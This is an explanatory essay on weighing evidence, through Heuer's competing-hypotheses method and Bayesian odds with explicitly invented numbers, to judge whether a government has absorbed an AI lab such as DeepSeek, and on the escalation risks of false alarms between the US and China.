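DeepSeek restricts its staff's travel but still publishes its methods, and it appears by name in Chinese military tenders. An observer has to weigh such facts together to judge whether the state has absorbed a lab. One way is to list the possible explanations, estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one, and adjust an initial guess accordingly.

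### Listing the rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a well-known procedure for comparing explanations. He complained in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) that analysts usually pick the explanation they already suspect, find that the evidence fits it, and stop. They don't notice that most of the evidence fits other explanations just as well.

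Heuer's remedy is a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time, asks how well it fits each explanation, and discards anything that fits them all equally. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. The analyst then looks for evidence against each explanation and checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.

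A grid for an AI lab might look like this. The entries are rough judgements.

| Observation | The lab is absorbed | The state only guards the lab | The lab acts for business reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff need official permission to go abroad | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The lab keeps publishing its methods | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| The lab publishes much less | Likely | Possible | Likely |
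| A military body has first claim on most of the lab's chips | Likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

A requirement that staff get official permission to travel is good evidence that the state is involved in a lab, but it doesn't help show whether the state has absorbed the lab or only guards it. A military claim on the lab's chips would help distinguish the two.

Observers can easily overlook an explanation. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, another chapter of the book, Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics estimated how often different causes keep a car from starting. Some had a full list of causes, and others had a list that left out three major ones. The mechanics with the short list should have assigned all the cases from the missing causes to "other problems", but they assigned only about half of them. An observer who forgets that labs publish less between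 generations of models will probably likewise overestimate how likely the remaining explanations are.

### Whether the method improves judgement

American and British government handbooks recommend Heuer's method, but experiments give little evidence that it makes people more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups and trained one group in the method. Everyone then estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four invented tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The trained analysts' estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained analysts' by 21, a difference that could have been due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33.

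The trained analysts were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but their answers were no more accurate. One likely reason is that the method adds up only the evidence against each explanation. Suppose one explanation fits four facts very well but clashes badly with a fifth, while another fits almost nothing but clashes only mildly with one fact. The method ranks the second explanation higher. It also does not account for how common each explanation is to begin with.

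Later experiments have been no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, and the method gave no advantage. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested it on 159 psychologists and psychology students who acted as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Participants who were told that the defence had hired them emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the accusing side did, and Heuer's method did not significantly reduce this bias. Someone who studies Chinese labs for an American agency, or American labs for a Chinese one, also works for one side.

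These results are also a reason to be cautious about the calculation below. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested a step-by-step version of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, and found that it did not improve accuracy either.

Correcting and averaging people's answers did help. The four probabilities in the tribe experiment should have added up to 100 per cent, but they averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the trained one. Mandel and his co-authors cut the average error by 35 per cent by adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100 per cent, and by 61 per cent when they also averaged the answers of all 50 analysts. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three people, so it is probably worth asking two colleagues to make separate estimates before anyone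 discusses them.

The calculation is still useful because it helps people find where they disagree. Two analysts who argue about whether DeepSeek's travel rule is "suspicious" may disagree only about how many other labs have a similar one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is illustrative, because nobody has counted absorbed labs or measured how often they restrict travel.

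Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labs are absorbed, so the starting probability is 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of the absorbed labs and 10 per cent of the other 900 have a travel rule, then 90 absorbed labs and 90 unabsorbed ones have one, and a lab with a travel rule has a 50 per cent chance of being absorbed. This resembles the situation in March 2025, when DeepSeek was the only private lab known to limit its staff's travel.

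Now suppose the travel rule spreads, as it had by autumn 2026, and 60 per cent of the unabsorbed labs have it. The same 90 absorbed labs have the rule, but so do 540 unabsorbed ones. The probability that a lab with the rule is absorbed is therefore 90 out of 630, or about 14 per cent.

This fall could happen just because the state had started guarding more labs. Suppose guarded labs have the rule as often as absorbed ones, and labs the state leaves alone never have it. If the state guards 100 unabsorbed labs, 90 of them have the rule, and if it guards 600, 540 do. The travel rule is then strong evidence that a lab is either guarded or absorbed, but it doesn't help tell which.

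A lab's publication record helps to show whether it has been absorbed. Suppose that 30 per cent of the absorbed labs with a travel rule keep publishing, against 80 per cent of the unabsorbed labs with one. Then 27 absorbed labs and 432 unabsorbed labs keep publishing, so continued publication lowers the probability of absorption from 14 per cent to about 6. Publications fall sharply at the other 63 absorbed labs and 108 unabsorbed ones, so a sharp fall raises the probability to about 37 per cent.

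The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio for the widespread travel rule is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, which changes the odds to 1 to 6. The ratio for continued publication is 0.3 divided by 0.8, or 0.375, and the ratio for a sharp fall in publication is 0.7 divided by 0.2, or 3.5.

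Many people find the counts easier to follow. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which only 53 per cent of intelligence analysts consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable, compared with 83 per cent after brief training with diagrams that break a problem down into counts.

The starting figure makes a large difference to the result:

| Starting figure | Travel rule, when rare | Travel rule, when common | Common rule and continued publication | Common rule and a sharp fall in publication |
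|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% | 7% | 3% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 6% | 37% |
| 30% | 79% | 39% | 19% | 69% |

Someone who starts at 30 per cent and then sees the lab publish as usual will still be more suspicious than someone who starts at 10 per cent and knows only about the travel rule, though the two may agree about every piece of evidence. The starting figure should be somewhat higher for a lab already known to supply the armed forces than for one with no known government customers, but nobody can say how much higher. Trying several starting figures is therefore better than defending one.

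The other estimates need the same treatment. If 80 per cent of unabsorbed labs had the travel rule, rather than 60 per cent, the rule would raise the starting estimate of 10 per cent to only 11 per cent.

The observer may also doubt that the rule exists, since most reports of travel limits come from unnamed sources. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* warns that analysts tend either to reject a doubtful report completely or to treat it as certain. In the March 2025 example, an observer might be only 70 per cent sure, after reading the report, that the lab has a travel rule. The probability of absorption is 50 per cent if the rule exists and about 1 per cent if it doesn't. Weighting these by 70 and 30 per cent gives an overall probability of about 35 per cent.

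### Evidence that should not count twice

An observer can multiply likelihood ratios only if each new piece of evidence adds something to the earlier evidence. Applying the ratio of 1.5 to each of ten articles that rewrite one Bloomberg report would raise the probability of absorption from 10 per cent to 87 per cent, when the single report justifies a rise to only 14 per cent.

Heuer warned that many related reports may be no more informative than one, but people find this hard to take into account. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* describes experiments on legal evidence and reports that people who combine a lot of testimony tend to double-count the redundant parts. Heuer's grid may encourage this mistake, because every report can get its own row. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which users of his method treated two perfectly matching clues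 as independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the mistake more common.

Markers can also overlap because the same order produced them. For example, officials who fear leaks might tell a lab both to restrict travel and to publish less. In the earlier example, only 20 per cent of unabsorbed labs with a travel rule would show a sharp fall in publication. If one order often covers both, that figure might be 60 per cent. A sharp fall would then raise the probability of absorption from 14 per cent to only about 16 per cent, instead of 37 per cent.

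An observer can check whether two signs overlap by asking how surprising the second would be at a lab that has the first but that the state has not absorbed. For example, engineers who need permission to travel are likely to miss foreign conferences whether or not the state has absorbed their lab, so their absence should add little evidence.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a single order or plan must explain everything. The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), also from Heuer's book, warns that people overestimate how far other countries follow a coherent, coordinated plan. A Chinese province may screen investors while a company holds on to its engineers and a ministry drafts export rules, without anyone having planned all three.

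### Common errors and how to spot them

One common error is to count only the labs that made the news. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer discusses the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Reporters are more likely to write about passports at DeepSeek than at a lab nobody has heard of. If 60 per cent of unabsorbed labs had a travel rule but an observer knew about only a sixth of those rules, the observer would put the figure at 10 per cent and wrongly conclude that a lab with the rule had a 50 per cent chance of being absorbed. A list of labs with no uneventful ones is a sign of this error. It is better to write the list before searching for restrictions, and to record "nothing reported" separately from "no restriction".

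Some people treat missing evidence as proof of concealment, as American analysts did over Iraq's weapons. The calculation makes this error easy to catch, because under each explanation the probabilities of a sharp fall in publication and of no sharp fall must add up to 100 per cent. So if a sharp fall makes absorption more likely, the absence of one must make it less likely.

A lack of evidence doesn't rule out state control either. Before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer thought the agencies had treated an unproven explanation as a disproved one. They should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations that India was trying to hide.

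For AI labs, this means asking how often direct evidence would become public. Suppose outsiders would hear of a military claim on a lab's chips for one in five absorbed labs, and would hear a false report of such a claim for one in 200 other labs. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of absorption from 6 per cent to about 5 per cent, while hearing a report would raise it to about 71 per cent.

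A small secret team is easy to miss because the rest of the lab can keep publishing as before. A low probability of absorption therefore does not imply a low probability of any military work. An observer who cares about small teams should estimate the probability that one exists separately, using other evidence such as contracts or the later careers of specialists who leave.

Deception is harder to deal with because it leaves little evidence when it succeeds. Heuer advises analysts to consider whether the other side has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, and to note which evidence would be easiest to fake. A government that had absorbed a lab could tell it to keep publishing minor papers to avoid making foreigners suspicious. The government would lose much more if the lab kept giving away its best model with a detailed report on how to build it. So deception becomes more plausible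 if the papers continue but contain less and less that a competitor could use.

Even if some labs publish to hide their absorption, continued publication is evidence of absorption only if absorbed labs are more likely than ordinary ones to publish. In the example, if 80 per cent of absorbed labs kept publishing as a pretence, publication would be equally common at both kinds of lab, and the probability of absorption would stay at 14 per cent.

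### What a false alarm can cost

A false alarm can worsen the security dilemma, in which each government's precautions alarm the other. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and the two sides cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A passport rule looks the same from abroad whether officials want to protect trade secrets or hide a weapons programme.

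*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why AI could make this worse. Governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. In a crisis, both may think they would win. Some people also believe that the first country to develop AI far more capable than people could dominate the world. Rendall and his co-authors think that even the possibility of such dominance could set off an intense arms race.

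According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. The review describes a model that combines the security dilemma with a patent race, in which uncertainty and the rewards for being first also drive the competitors. If that model is right, labs would keep many secrets even if their governments trusted each other completely.

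A false alarm could grow if American officials took the Chinese travel rules as a sign of a secret weapons programme and moved foreign engineers off sensitive projects at American labs. Chinese officials might hear about this, suspect that the projects had become military, and add more people to their travel restriction list. Each government would then have more reason to be afraid, although neither had started a military project.

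Each government would also become worse at judging whether the others had absorbed their labs. As governments guarded more labs, travel rules and silence would become more common at labs they had not absorbed, so these signs would be weaker evidence of absorption.

Nobody has shown that the United States and China have gone through this whole cycle. The closest example is the July 2026 discussion in China about limiting foreign access to its best models, which Reuters linked partly to worry about Anthropic's Mythos. But officials also had commercial reasons to consider those limits, and they were worried about an American model's abilities rather than secrecy at an American lab.

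Researchers disagree about how dangerous such a race could become. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, partly because a state falling behind might attack its rival. They argue that every state would gain from mutual restraint. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might risk war if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

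Labs that misread a passport rule might wrongly believe a rival had put its best models under military command, and hurry their safety work as a result. That is more likely than a war, which seems far-fetched. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to work on AI safety, both alone and with others.

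Ignoring a real military programme could also be disastrous, so the response should depend on both the probability of a programme and the harm each mistake would do. If, again with invented numbers, failing to respond to a real case were five times as harmful as responding to a false one, a response would be worthwhile above a probability of one in six, or about 17 per cent. A common travel rule alone (14 per cent) would not justify it, but the rule plus an unexplained fall in publication (37 per cent) would. Steps that take little effort and are unlikely to alarm anyone, such as checking a translation or asking a conference organiser who attended, are worth taking at much lower probabilities.

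### A log for tracking a lab

A simple log can prevent several of these errors. These entries cover three Chinese restrictions and one American one:

| Date | Original source | Issuing body | Legal basis | People covered | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Information, citing three unnamed people | DeepSeek's executives | None reported | Some of DeepSeek's model developers | Protecting trade secrets and keeping staff |
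| 26 May 2026 | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people | Government agencies, not named | Not stated | Selected AI specialists at several private firms | Preventing leaks |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, which received the order | US Commerce Department | Export control rules | Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff | Concern about a way round Fable's safeguards |
| 28 September 2026 | Bloomberg, perhaps with some of the same sources as in May | Government agencies, not named | Not stated | Families of some AI and chip executives | Stopping executives from moving abroad |

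The log should list a retelling under the original report, not as a separate entry. It also needs entries for normal behaviour, such as a new paper or a talk abroad, or it will contain only reasons for suspicion.

If an entry turns out to be wrong, the observer should remove it and repeat the calculation from the start. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some that they were good at it and others that they were bad, regardless of how they had done. Even after the researchers admitted this, people kept their mistaken views of their ability. Someone who has believed for a year that the Chinese government confiscated DeepSeek employees' passports may likewise stay suspicious after learning that the original report did not say so.

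Heuer also recommends deciding in advance what would change the conclusion, because this makes it harder to explain an awkward fact away later. These combinations would be reasonable ones to write down:

- If a travel rule covers selected people at many labs and the lab in question still publishes its methods, absorption becomes slightly less likely than the starting figure.
- If one lab restricts junior and senior staff alike and stops explaining its methods, while similar labs do neither, absorption becomes clearly more likely.
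- If a lab's leading researchers stop signing its papers but remain on its staff, and a separate source shows that a military body sets their work or has first claim on most of the chips, absorption becomes the best explanation.
- If the travel limits end, the researchers speak abroad again and the lab releases its strongest model with a full report, the probability should fall below the starting figure, although a small secret team could still exist.
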